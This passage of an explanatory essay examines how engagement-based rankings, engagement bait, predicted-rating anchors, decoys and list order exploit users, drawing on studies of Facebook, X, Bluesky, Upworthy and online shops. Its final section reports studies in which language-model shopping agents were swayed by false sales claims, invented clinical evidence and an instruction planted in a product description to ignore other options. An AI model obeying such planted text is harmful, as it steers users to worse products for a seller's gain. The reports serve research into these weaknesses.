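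A recommender that ranks by predicted clicks and replies would favour the version with hostile comments, even though those comments reduced support for the organisation. The experiment deliberately excluded such ranking, so it shows that the incentive exists but not that a recommender would promote such posts in practice. Every post was progressive, so the effect of disagreement cannot be separated from the effect of conservative comments in particular. Creators can also seek the same reward directly by asking for comments or tags, a practice the next section examines.

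### Rankings that reward the most active users

People who like, share and comment differ from people who only read, so a ranking that rewards those actions gives the active users more influence. For *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues built a small news ranker to measure the consequences. Participants stated their position on a subject such as immigration or vaccination, then saw ten articles about a single event, two from each of five positions ranging from far left to far right. They clicked on one and could then like it, share it, do both or do neither.

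Each click adds to the article's popularity, which determines its place in the list for later participants. The left, centre and right groups each have a list, and the amounts added are

own group's list: 1 + η × h

other groups' lists: (1 − λ) × (1 + η × h)

where h is 1 if the participant liked or shared the article and 0 otherwise. The reward for active engagement is η, and λ is the degree of personalisation. The experiment compared a neutral ranking, with both set to zero, with one where η was 100 and λ was 1. In the second, an article that someone opened and liked gained 101 points in their own group's list and none in the others.

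In a preliminary experiment with 432 people, those with strong views liked or shared about half the articles they opened, while moderates and centrists liked or shared 30 to 40 per cent. An article's position in the list had a mild effect on clicks. Each place up the list made an article 9 per cent more likely to be clicked, so an article was about 2.2 times as likely to be clicked at the top as at the bottom.

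In the main experiment, 1,534 people used 24 separate rankings, with about 250 visits to each. Under the neutral ranking, centrist articles had an average position of 2.4. Under the other ranking, they fell to 5.5 for right-leaning users, while far-right articles rose from 7.7 to 3.2. Among users on both the left and the right, clicks on extreme articles from their own side increased by about 20 per cent, mostly replacing clicks on centrist articles.

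Participants saw no counts, and the page presented the list as search results, so popularity influenced them only through the order of the items. A platform would therefore not remove this effect by hiding its like counts. D'Ignazi and colleagues changed both settings together and separated them only in simulations, where personalisation had the larger effect. A reward of 100 is also an extreme choice, although the simulated effects grew steadily across the whole range.

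### Misjudging one's own group

People learn what their group thinks partly from what they see its members post. Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what people believe others commonly do, from injunctive norms, which are what they believe others approve of. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review of research on misinformation, gives an example of people misjudging an injunctive norm. Students may privately dislike binge drinking but drink to fit in because they think their fellow students accept it more than they do. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

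A feed can cause the same kind of mistake by showing people a skewed sample. If one in twenty of a person's contacts posts angrily about politics, but those posts attract the most replies and fill a quarter of the feed, the person may reasonably conclude that anger is common. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated social network. Ranking by engagement over-represented political posts that were moral, emotional and aligned with the reader's own side. Participants then overestimated how normal it was to post such things, which helped to explain why they intended to post more of them. A "bridging" algorithm, which favours posts that appeal across political divides, reduced this content but also led people to underestimate how common some of it was.

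### The Bluesky experiment

William Brady, a psychologist at Northwestern University, and his colleagues tested the idea on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. This allowed the researchers to control the ranking. They recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans and randomly assigned them to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, as large platforms do. Another showed the newest posts first. The team designed the third, called "diversified extremity", to reduce the influence of extreme users. The researchers also classified about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week.

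Descriptions of the third feed differ on whether it ranks posts by their content. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) quotes Brady as denying that it makes any "top-down decision about content itself", and describes it as reducing the reach of the accounts that engagement ranking usually amplifies. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) lists three components: ranking very frequent posters lower, making toxic posts less likely to appear and making constructive ones more likely. If the feed screens for toxicity, the fall in toxic posts is partly a result of that screening, and is weaker evidence of what happens when extreme users lose influence.

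According to reading notes on the resulting *Nature* paper, *Redesigning Algorithms to Intervene on Social Norm Misperceptions During a National Election* (2026), the engagement feed contained 5 per cent more posts about group conflict, morality or strong emotion than the newest-first feed before the election and 23 per cent more after it. Moral outrage increased most, by up to 79 per cent, while political posts increased by up to 57 per cent and toxic posts by 13 to 17 per cent. The diversified feed contained 6 to 7 per cent less conflict, moral and emotional material than the engagement feed, and also less outrage and toxicity.

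After the election, people on the engagement feed rated their network's dislike of the other party about 4.5 points higher on the survey's scale than people on the newest-first feed did. They also became less accurate about what their network considered acceptable, but the error was not in the direction the researchers expected. They saw more toxic posts but thought their network tolerated such posts less than it did. Brady explains in Kellogg Insight that toxic posts often start fights, which readers take as a sign of disapproval. (The university's press release quotes him saying the reverse, but the reading notes match Kellogg Insight.) This finding need not contradict the one from the simulated network, where people misjudged how common such posts were, because a person can think that a behaviour is both common and unpopular. The diversified feed made people more accurate about what their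 network considered acceptable but did not significantly change how much hostility they perceived.

The engagement feed also reduced people's enjoyment of Bluesky after the election, while the diversified feed preserved or improved it. Ranking by engagement therefore left users worse off in both accuracy and enjoyment. Exploitation also requires a gain for the system, but there is no evidence of one here, since the feed did not significantly change how much participants posted, liked or shared. Any gain may come from a small minority. Only 13.6 per cent of participants ever engaged with toxic posts, and the most active 5 per cent accounted for three quarters of that engagement. A ranker trained on these reactions would order everyone's feed based mainly on the behaviour of about a hundred of the 2,000 participants.

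Bluesky's users lean left, and eight weeks is a short time for opinions to change. The researchers could rule out large effects on behaviour but not small ones. A later section covers experiments on other platforms, which give some idea of how far the results generalise.

### When popularity is a good guide

Popularity cues often help people find good things. In Music Lab, better songs were more successful on average even where people could see the counts, and a listener with time for only three songs would have been unwise to ignore the counts. Glenski and Weninger describe an experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which a random order, which ignores popularity, produced the least biased ratings but risked showing people a lot of dull material.

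A popularity count is most useful when many people have judged the item for themselves before the count influences anyone. Fujisaki and Yang (2026), in *Hijacking online reviews*, examined this by simulating 50 products of varying quality. Each product first received between zero and ten honest reviews. One dishonest reviewer then gave the worst product the highest rating and the best product the lowest. Later users arrived one at a time, tended to pick products with high displayed averages, and rated their picks honestly.

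The two fake ratings did the most damage when there were few honest ones to offset them. Suppose honest reviewers would give a bad product two stars. One fake five-star rating produces an average of 5.0 if nobody else has reviewed it, 3.0 after two honest reviews and 2.3 after ten. When a good product has a false one-star rating, few people choose it, so it gets few honest ratings to correct its average.

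In the simulation, a reviewer who rated many products dishonestly did less harm than one who targeted two, because false ratings on many products partly evened out the differences that draw attention to particular ones. Contrarian users, who preferred products with low average ratings, provided some protection. A moderate share of them stopped bad products from rising but did less to help good ones recover. The simulation leaves out fraud detection and written reviews, so it is a more reliable guide to the direction of these effects than to their size on a real site.

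Early distortions are therefore most dangerous for new and obscure items, and a platform could reduce them by hiding an item's score until enough people have rated it without seeing it. A larger count does not help if it measures the wrong thing. Ten thousand comments may only mean that people are arguing about a product, so they are not good evidence that people like it, as ten thousand honest ratings would be.

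## Engagement bait and content that provokes

If a ranking formula rewards comments, creators have a reason to write posts that start arguments. Engagement bait is content written to draw reactions, comments, tags or clicks so that it reaches more people, whether or not it is worth reading. Facebook uses the term only for posts that ask people to react, but here it also covers misleading headlines and posts meant to make people angry. These three kinds of bait exploit different mental shortcuts.

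Clickbait is a headline or thumbnail that withholds the main fact or promises more than the content delivers. It relies on curiosity, since people who notice a gap in what they know tend to assume that the missing piece is worth having. That is a fair assumption when a friend breaks off mid-story, but not when an editor has left out the one fact that would have shown readers the content wasn't worth their time.

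In a reaction request, the person posting asks for engagement outright. SiliconANGLE's *Facebook demotes spammy posts begging for likes and comments* (2017) lists Facebook's five categories of request: to vote, react, share, tag or comment. Vote baiting, for instance, means asking people to choose between options by leaving a particular reaction. Such posts rely on people's readiness to grant small favours, and a tag, like a read receipt, makes it awkward to ignore a friend. As comments accumulate, they serve as social proof for later readers.

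Posts written to anger people, often called rage bait, rely on the attention people give to threats and hostility. They also rely on the urge to answer back, since even a reply meant as a rebuke counts as engagement. In *Pay Attention* (2024), a call to regulate the market for attention, Michel and Gandon argue that seeing other people's indignation presses us to take sides and display our morality in public.

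A post may ask people to share a missing child's photograph, or make readers furious by reporting real corruption, but neither post is bait if its author has a better reason for posting it than reach. This makes bait hard to detect automatically, because the author's reason has to be inferred from the post alone.

### What Upworthy's headline tests found

The best evidence on headlines comes from Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012 and famous for clickbait. Its editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story. They then tested the most promising ones by showing them to different visitors at random and counting the clicks. One early success was a video originally titled "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family". Upworthy renamed it "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", and it drew 17 million views.

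*When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) used Upworthy's records to examine how much information a headline should hold back. Laboratory work suggests that people are most curious when they are about half sure of an answer, and lose interest when they know almost nothing or almost everything. The researchers scored headlines for concreteness on a scale up to 5, where "tomato" scores 5 and "idea" scores 1.62, and compared headlines in 8,977 tests. The more concrete headlines got more clicks in tests where the headlines were vague on average, but fewer in tests where they were already concrete.

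A headline can be too vague, but Upworthy's editors rarely wrote ones that were. Only 8.7 per cent of tests fell in the range where more concrete headlines got more clicks, while 50.9 per cent fell in the range where vaguer ones did. The gains were modest. At the most concrete extreme, the model predicts a click rate of 1.17 per cent for a vaguer headline and 1.06 per cent for a more concrete one. Upworthy's visitors may also have liked vague headlines more than most people do.

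Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used the same archive to study negative words. Of the 22,743 experiments from January 2013 to April 2015, they kept the 12,448 that tested more than one headline. These covered 53,699 headlines, shown 205 million times and clicked 2.8 million times. All the headlines in a test led to the same story, so differences between stories could not explain differences in clicks. They counted positive words such as "love" and negative ones such as "wrong" and "awful".

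In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent. The average click rate was 1.39 per cent, so a negative word brought about three more clicks for every 10,000 showings. The gain on one story is small, but an editor who tests every headline can get it repeatedly. The effect appeared even though Upworthy presented itself as a source of positive news.

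Upworthy randomized which headline each reader saw, but not how many negative words each headline contained. Headlines with more negative words may have differed in other ways, and the researchers could adjust for only some of these, such as length and complexity.

The results for particular emotions were more mixed. Words linked to sadness raised clicks, words linked to joy or fear lowered them, and words linked to anger had no clear effect. Michel and Gandon cite the study as evidence that people are more likely to read material conveying anger and indignation, but its main results do not support that, although an exploratory analysis did link outrage and disapproval to more clicks. Robertson and colleagues suggest that people have different motives for clicking and sharing. Unlike a private click, a share reveals something about the sharer to other people.

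In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden studied public engagement on Facebook and Twitter before the 2020 American election and found that posts about the opposing political side drew a lot of it. They caution that this is a correlation. The hostility may have caused the engagement, or the platforms' algorithms may have shown hostile posts to more people. If hostility does drive engagement, a system that counts replies and shares will promote angry posts more than one that counts clicks.

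### A reaction request in the scoring formula

Under the simplified scoring formula from the first section, a post that asks for reactions can outscore a more useful one. Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a useful article, a 1 per cent chance of commenting on it and a 1 per cent chance of sharing it, with an expected reading time of 0.5 minutes. For a competing post that asks readers to tag a friend, the same user's chances are 8, 20 and 5 per cent, and the expected time is 0.4 minutes.

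| Contribution to the score | Useful article | "Tag a friend" post |
|---|---|---|
| Like (weight 1) | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Comment (weight 3) | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Share (weight 10) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Viewing time in minutes (weight 4) | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Total before penalties | 2.23 | 2.78 |
| Total if the detector gives the post 0.02 | 2.23 | 2.58 |
| Total if the detector gives the post 0.10 | 2.23 | 1.78 |

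The user is more likely to like the article and would spend longer on it, but comments and shares put the other post ahead. The final order depends on the clickbait detector, assuming that it also covers reaction requests. If the detector gives the post a 2 per cent probability of being bait, the post still ranks above the article. At 10 per cent, it scores well below the article. The order changes at 5.5 per cent.

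The weights matter as much as the detector. If the platform cut the weight of a comment from 3 to 1, the article would score 2.21 and the post 2.18, even with the detector at 2 per cent. A platform can reduce bait by recognising it better or by giving less weight to the comments it attracts, but a lower weight also reduces the score of every honest post that people want to discuss.

### Facebook's changes of 2017 and 2018

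Facebook first tried detecting engagement bait, and in December 2017 it announced that it would rank such posts lower. Silverman and Huang (2017), in *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook*, gave the example "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" Facebook's staff had sorted hundreds of thousands of posts into types to train a detector. Individual posts that used bait would lose reach at once. Pages, the public profiles of publishers and businesses, would lose more if they used it repeatedly, but they had several weeks to adapt. Facebook said the change would not hurt posts that asked for help, advice or recommendations, such as a missing child report or a request for travel tips.

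The detector covered only posts in English at first. Facebook extended it to 22 more languages by the end of June 2018, to comments in November and to the sound in videos in January 2019. Before the last two changes, a creator could presumably have avoided detection by making the request in a comment or saying it aloud in a video.

In 2018 Facebook also changed its objective in a way that worked against the detector. The new measure, "meaningful social interactions", combined the predicted probabilities of likes, reactions, comments and reshares, and adjusted the total for how close the user was to whoever posted. Facebook said it wanted people to see more from friends and family and less from media companies and brands. Frances Haugen, a former employee, later disclosed internal documents that included the measure's weights.

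In his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan uses these documents to reconstruct what happened. Facebook gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. In 2019 the company realised that viral posts were much more likely than others to contain misinformation and other harmful material. Posts that provoked outrage and division were gaining reach, the opposite of what Facebook had intended. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5.

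The invented example shows roughly how much such a change can matter, although Facebook's other weights were different. With a share weight of 30, the "tag a friend" post would rank below the article only if the detector scored it above 13.5 per cent. Lowering the share weight to 1.5 would reduce that threshold to 2.1 per cent.

But Facebook kept the weight of comments high, and after the cut they counted for far more than any other reaction. Narayanan suspects that this correction backfired too, because it would have helped posts that goad people into commenting. He quotes a former social media producer who said that Fox News deliberately posted divisive material to get comments. He cannot confirm his suspicion because the disclosed documents mostly end in 2020. It is plausible, though, because a detector trained to spot requests for comments would miss a post that gets them by insulting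 many of its readers.

### Comparing the feed with what people said they wanted

A feed may be full of angry posts because its user chose to follow angry people, so the posts alone don't prove that the algorithm is exploiting anyone. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter to separate the algorithm's effect from the user's choices.

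In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Comparing the two lists shows what the ranking adds beyond the person's choice of whom to follow. People might want the angriest posts from those accounts but have no way to ask for them, so the researchers mixed the tweets in random order and asked, for each one, whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

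They measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the newest tweets vary. Tweets in the engagement ranking expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24. Readers felt worse about the other side after reading them, by 0.17, but also slightly happier.

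Overall, people wanted the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking slightly more than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they wanted the algorithm's choices less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the service than newest-first order did.

This comes close to the definition of exploitation, at least for political posts, because the company gained more of users' time while showing them posts they said they did not want. But the extra time came from the whole ranking, and nobody has shown that the angry political tweets produced any of it. Quick survey answers are also only a rough guide to people's considered standards, particularly if people are reluctant to admit that they enjoy a fight.

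Milli and colleagues then sorted each person's roughly 20 tweets by what the person had said they wanted and kept the top ten. This list was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. By contrast, Agan and colleagues had found that ranking Facebook posts by stated wishes gave more prominence to posts by people of other races and religions. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own party partly by deliberate choice, whereas racial and religious favouritism may be more automatic. Each person's pool also had only about 20 tweets, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so it may have included few civil tweets from the other side.

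The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, rate the tweets for anger, partisanship and hostility. They found a similar pattern, so the result does not depend only on how readers perceived the tweets.

### Newer audits of X and TikTok

Twitter, now X, has since rewritten much of its ranking system, but audits still find that its algorithmic feed favours provocative posts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares the For You feed with the newest-first Following feed. Toxic posts made up 3.9 per cent of the Following feed and about 5.4 per cent of For You. That is an increase of 39 per cent, though the estimate ranges from 14 to 70 per cent. The increase was 80 per cent for left-leaning users, while right-leaning users saw no clear change.

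Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, offer a possible reason for this kind of split. They collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024 and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, such as tradition, caring or conformity. They compared these with the values the users said they held. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the ones the algorithm promoted tended to have a slight negative correlation with users' values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

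The researchers suspect that replies create a loop, in which someone who argues with a post is shown more posts like it and argues with those too. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and those that Democrats replied to were slightly at odds with their values. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement, but X's formula gave a predicted reply far more weight than a like. X has since cut the weight of a reply, which should weaken the loop if it exists. The evidence is thin, since it rests on 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and the researchers say the loop still needs to be tested by experiment.

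*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 experiments with accounts that imitated Democratic or Republican users. Across more than 280,000 recommendations, the two kinds of account received systematically different amounts of partisan material. This finding concerns political balance and does not show whether anger helped videos spread.

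Audits of this kind can detect a skew but don't identify its cause. Bekavac and Mayer note that the skew could come from the choice of candidate posts, the ranking weights or a boost for paying accounts, and that published code can help distinguish these causes. The posts themselves are another possible cause, because creators respond to what the ranking rewards.

### How creators learn what pays

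Creators do not need to know the formula, because they can post, look at the numbers, and write more of whatever did well. Upworthy did this systematically, with a controlled experiment for each story, and other publishers copied its methods. Most creators do it by trial and error. Narayanan cites research finding that American politicians became less civil on Twitter because uncivil posts got more attention.

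Engagement numbers strongly influence what creators make because engagement is so uneven. According to figures Narayanan cites, an account's most viewed video typically gets 64 times as many views as its median video on TikTok, and 40 times as many on YouTube. One hit can therefore matter more than months of steady work. He argues that a post only 10 per cent more engaging than another may get a hundred times the reach, because the ranking compounds a small advantage. Some creators respond by posting a lot of lower-quality material in the hope that something goes viral.

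Luck makes it hard for creators to learn what works. Narayanan describes a 2016 attempt to predict how often a tweet would be retweeted, in which the tweet's content barely improved predictions based on who had posted it. A creator may think a post succeeded because of an insult when it succeeded because of its timing. But useless habits bring creators no gain on average, while those who happen on something the ranking does reward will keep gaining followers, and others will imitate them.

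This adaptation also affects the audits. Milli and colleagues used newest-first tweets as their baseline, but people who write for an engagement ranking post the same tweets to everyone. If years of ranking had already led Twitter's users to write angrier tweets, both lists would contain the extra anger, and the comparison would understate the ranking's effect. The algorithm may also have influenced whom people followed.

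### Does bait drive users away?

Platforms reply that bait annoys people and drives them away, so a company that wants to be profitable in ten years will get rid of it without being forced to. Facebook said it acted in 2017 because users had told it they disliked these posts, and YouTube stopped ranking by clicks when misleading thumbnails became widespread. Milli and colleagues also cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention.

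Upworthy's records also offer some support. Click rates fell as the site aged, by far more than any effect of negative words. Robertson and colleagues suggest that readers grew used to the style, though changes in who visited the site could also explain the drop.

The argument is strongest for harms that users quickly notice and blame on the app. Companies test a change by giving it to a random group of users and comparing how often that group and other users open the app over the following days. If people feel worse after two hours of quarrelling on the app, fewer of them may return the next day, which the test will detect. Narayanan thinks companies are fairly good at avoiding this outcome.

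Slower regret is harder to detect. A person might enjoy an app for six months and then decide that it has done nothing for them. The company will have made many changes by then, and it rarely runs a test that long, so it cannot tell which change drove the person away.

Some harms would not show up in a retention test however long it ran. People who consume election misinformation may enjoy it and keep using the app. If it damages an election, the damage also reaches the comparison group and people who have never used the app, so the two groups may leave at the same rate. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the newest-first feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among those who had previously used the newest-first feed, 82 per cent of those moved to the algorithmic feed reported using X at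 least as much as before, compared with 77 per cent of those who stayed on newest-first. The users who were moved reported no significant change in wellbeing, but their views on policy and current events became more conservative. A company looking only at retention would have seen a success and missed the shift in views, whether or not that shift is a harm.

Another problem with the reply is that each creator bears only a tiny part of the damage that bait does to the platform. When a headline disappoints, the reader may think less of the whole feed, but the creator still gets the click. Even a platform that would profit from less bait therefore has to change what its ranking rewards.

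Facebook surveyed users about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", trained a model on the answers, and found that posts with higher reach were more likely to be bad. In early 2021, it found that ranking those posts lower reduced objectionable material but also led people to open the app less often, and it released a weaker version instead. The first version's results might have improved with time, just as the results of sending extra notifications had worsened.

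## Anchors, decoys and list order in product recommendations

Online shops want sales, so the shortcuts that matter most to them are the ones people use to value and compare products. A shopper who is unsure what a song or a savings account is worth may judge it by the rating shown beside it, the other products on the page, or its place in the list.

### Predicted ratings as anchors

Some services show users a prediction of how much they will like an item, such as 4.5 stars. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, tested whether such a prediction acts as an anchor, pulling people's own ratings towards it. An early version of the paper, in Felfernig, Chen and Mandl's *RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems* (2011), describes three experiments.

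In one experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of five stars. The researchers told some of them that a recommender predicted they would give it 1.5 stars, and told others that it predicted 4.5, but both numbers were made up. People who saw the low number before watching gave the episode 2.78 stars on average, those who saw the high number gave it 3.48, and those who saw no prediction gave it 3.22. The gap of 0.70 stars between the low and high groups is about 0.7 standard deviations, conventionally a medium-to-large effect.

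The effect was about as large when people saw the number after the episode as when they saw it before, so the number probably affected how they chose a rating, not how they watched. That makes the effect harder to defend as reasonable trust. Before seeing a show, people may be wise to defer to a system that knows their taste, but once they have watched it, they have better evidence of their own.

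Trust did seem to matter, though. When the researchers described the recommender as an early test version, the gap fell to 0.25 stars. That remaining gap could be chance and, with about 30 people in each group, so could some of the fall. By contrast, Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune shifted people's estimates even though nobody had reason to think its number had anything to do with Africa.

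The other two experiments distorted the predictions of a working recommender. When 197 people watched shows that were new to them, those who saw a prediction 1.5 stars too high rated the show 0.40 stars above the true prediction, and those who saw one 1.5 stars too low rated it 0.12 stars below. When 61 people rated jokes, each star of distortion moved their ratings by about 0.35 stars. The correlation between the distortion and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so some people followed the displayed number closely and others not at all.

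These ratings then become training data. Adomavicius and colleagues ask how far repeated distortion could pull people but do not test it. If the figure from the jokes held for all ratings, and the system simply learned the ratings it received, an accidental one-star error would shrink to 0.35 stars in the next round and about 0.12 in the one after. But if a shop added a star to every prediction, its displayed ratings would settle about 1.5 stars too high, because customers' inflated ratings would add another half star.

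The same researchers found that anchors also affect what people will pay. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), they asked people to price digital songs that carried predicted ratings. According to *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems* (2018), their article for *MIT Sloan Management Review*, the 169 participants were students, and each extra star raised the price they would pay by 12 to 17 per cent. The Carlson School of Management, where some of the researchers work, gives 10 to 15 per cent. In the third experiment, everyone had to listen to a sample before naming a price. The effect remained, although the paper's appendix estimates it at about 60 per cent of its size in the first experiment.

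Changing the display reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (2019) compared seven ways of showing a prediction. The gap in ratings between people who saw inflated predictions and people who saw deflated ones was 0.80 stars when the prediction was a precise number and 0.45 stars when it was a two-way verdict. Adomavicius and colleagues found that this was partly because a prediction has more influence when its scale is similar to the one people use to answer.

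An honest prediction does not exploit people just because it happens to anchor them. A shop would be exploiting its customers, though, if it inflated its predictions to sell more expensive products and they ended up paying for things they would not otherwise have chosen. Jesse Bockstedt, one of the researchers, warns of this in Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game* (2020). The experiments suggest inflating predictions would work, but they don't show that any shop does it.

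Honest ratings can also be valuable. Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026, *Beyond the Stars*) found in an online experiment that ratings raised participants' earnings when everyone valued the same products. When tastes differed, average ratings did not change overall earnings but shifted them towards the type of consumer that early ratings happened to favour.

### Decoys

A decoy is an option that few people would choose but that makes a similar, better option more attractive. Take three cameras at the same price, adapted from an example by Erich Teppan and Alexander Felfernig in the 2011 workshop volume:

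| Camera | Resolution | Optical zoom |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 megapixels | 3× |
| B | 5 megapixels | 6× |
| C (decoy) | 6 megapixels | 2× |

Without C, the choice depends on whether the buyer cares more about resolution or zoom. C is worse than A on both, so it should not affect that choice, but adding it tends to move buyers from B to A. This is because buyers can easily see that A is better than C, whereas B has better zoom than C but lower resolution.

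A related trick makes an option look like a sensible compromise. *Consumer Decision Making and Configuration Systems*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of two data plans, one with 10 gigabytes for 30 a month and the other with 5 gigabytes for 15. Adding a third plan with 12 gigabytes for 50 makes the 10-gigabyte plan look moderate.

Teppan and Felfernig tested decoys on savings accounts in an online study with 535 valid sessions. Participants imagined investing €5,000 and chose between accounts paying 4.8 per cent with the money locked in for a year, 4.4 per cent for six months, or 4.0 per cent with no lock-in. Some also saw a fourth account that matched one of these but paid 0.1 percentage points less. A decoy for the six-month account raised its share of choices by 12.1 percentage points. Decoys for the other two accounts raised their shares by 1.5 and 6.8 points, though these increases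 could be due to chance.

They then used real accounts from an Austrian consumer site, with about 50 people in each group. One decoy raised its target's share from 34 to 48 per cent, though with groups this small the rise could be chance. The other three decoys didn't raise their targets' shares, partly because people chose the decoys instead. In one case, 18 per cent of people picked an account that paid 2.75 per cent, although another with the same two-year term paid 3.00. An option that is worse on the listed features may be better on one that isn't listed, and the researchers suspect that these people trusted the bank offering the lower rate more.

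Researchers dispute how well decoys work outside such tests. *The Decoy Effect and Recommendation Systems*, a study in *Information Systems Research*, brings the effect into research on recommenders and cites work on both sides. In 2014, Frederick, Lee and Baskin challenged the effect, as did Yang and Lynn separately. Simonson answered the same year with an article on "misguided replications". In 2020, Wu and Cosguner published a case study of an online diamond retailer that profited from decoys. Diamonds seem well suited to decoys because buyers compare many similar stones on price and a few listed grades.

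### First place in the list

People look at the top of a list first and often stop there. In the news experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, clicks fell with each place down the list. Trusting the top result is sensible if the ranker puts the best match there.

A common way to model the effect is to split a click into two steps:

P(click) = P(user looks at that position) × P(click, if the user looks)

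Suppose 60 per cent of shoppers look at the first kettle in a list and 10 per cent of those click on it, which gives a click rate of 6 per cent. Only 20 per cent look at the fifth kettle, but 20 per cent of those click, which gives 4 per cent. A system trained on raw clicks will rate the first kettle higher, although shoppers who see both are more likely to want the fifth. Engineers can correct for this by shuffling the order for some visitors to estimate how often people look at each position. This makes the system's ratings more accurate, but whichever product it lists first will still get extra clicks.

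A shop may also choose what goes first for its own benefit. Adomavicius (2017) describes recommenders that use an item's price, the probability that the customer will buy it and the profit on the sale. If a shopper has a 10 per cent chance of buying a kettle that earns the shop £4, the expected profit is 40p. A second kettle with a 7 per cent chance and a £9 profit is worth 63p, so a ranking by expected profit puts it first. The shop then profits when shoppers mistakenly assume that the first kettle is the best match for them.

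### When a language model does the choosing

People increasingly ask a language model which product to buy, and some let it place the order. The model could protect them from anchors and decoys by comparing every option with what they asked for, but two studies from 2026 found that irrelevant cues also affect language models.

In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 shopping requests, each with a short list of products. One product met every requirement and the others each missed one. The researchers then added a cue to an inferior product and counted how often the models still chose the right one. A claim that the inferior product had sold more than 10,000 units in the last month lowered the rate of correct choices by 18.5 to 24.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Attributing the product to a prestigious brand lowered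 it by 5.5 to 10 points. Changing the product's position in the list lowered it by at most 3 points, perhaps because a model reads the whole list.

A warning roughly halved the effect. When the researchers told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to guard against such biases and put quality first, the loss from the popularity claim fell from 19.5 points to 8.5, and the loss from the brand claim fell from 8.5 to 4.5.

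The cues mattered most when the options were close. In a hiring version of the test, false cues had almost no effect on GPT-4o if the best candidate was ahead on two of three criteria instead of one. This limits the harm to users, because someone who chooses the second-best of two similar products loses little, though the seller still gains a full sale.

In *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026), a study mainly of skincare brands, three models chose between one well-known brand and nine invented ones with identical specifications. They picked the known brand in all 670 trials. A good reputation is a fair way to break a tie, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. The preference was also weak, since an invented brand needed a rating only about 0.075 stars higher, on average, to win half the time. When the researchers varied specifications, list position and brand together, the products' ratings,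 prices and review counts explained 82.4 per cent of the variation in the models' rankings, position explained 6.5 per cent and brand 1.2 per cent.

They then kept the specifications identical and added sales copy to an invented brand's description. Without the copy, that brand won about 4 per cent of the time.

| Added copy | All three models | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
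| Invented clinical evidence | 73% | 99% | 69% | 55% |
| Social proof | 51% | 81% | 69% | 7% |
| Anchoring | 13% | 3% | 34% | 0% |
| Scarcity ("limited stock") | 12% | 1% | 32% | 0% |

*Share of trials in which the invented brand beat the known one.*

Two of the three models almost ignored anchoring and scarcity, but all three often accepted a made-up clinical trial. Chu and Hou estimate that the invented evidence had the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars or a 15.3 per cent discount, so a seller could presumably use it to sell a product that was worse by about that much.

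Each seller has a strong incentive to write such copy, even though sellers gain little when they all do. When one invented brand used it against the known brand and eight other invented brands, the known brand's share of recommendations fell from 100 to 19.8 per cent. When all nine invented brands used it, the known brand's share was 93.8 per cent. But when only some of them used it, the models never recommended the ones that didn't.

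Newer models have overtaken those in both studies, so the exact figures may not apply to current models. Progress was uneven even among the tested models. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 46 points when an inferior product's description included an instruction to ignore the other options. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, resisted that instruction, but the popularity claim affected both models about equally.

### Who is exploited?

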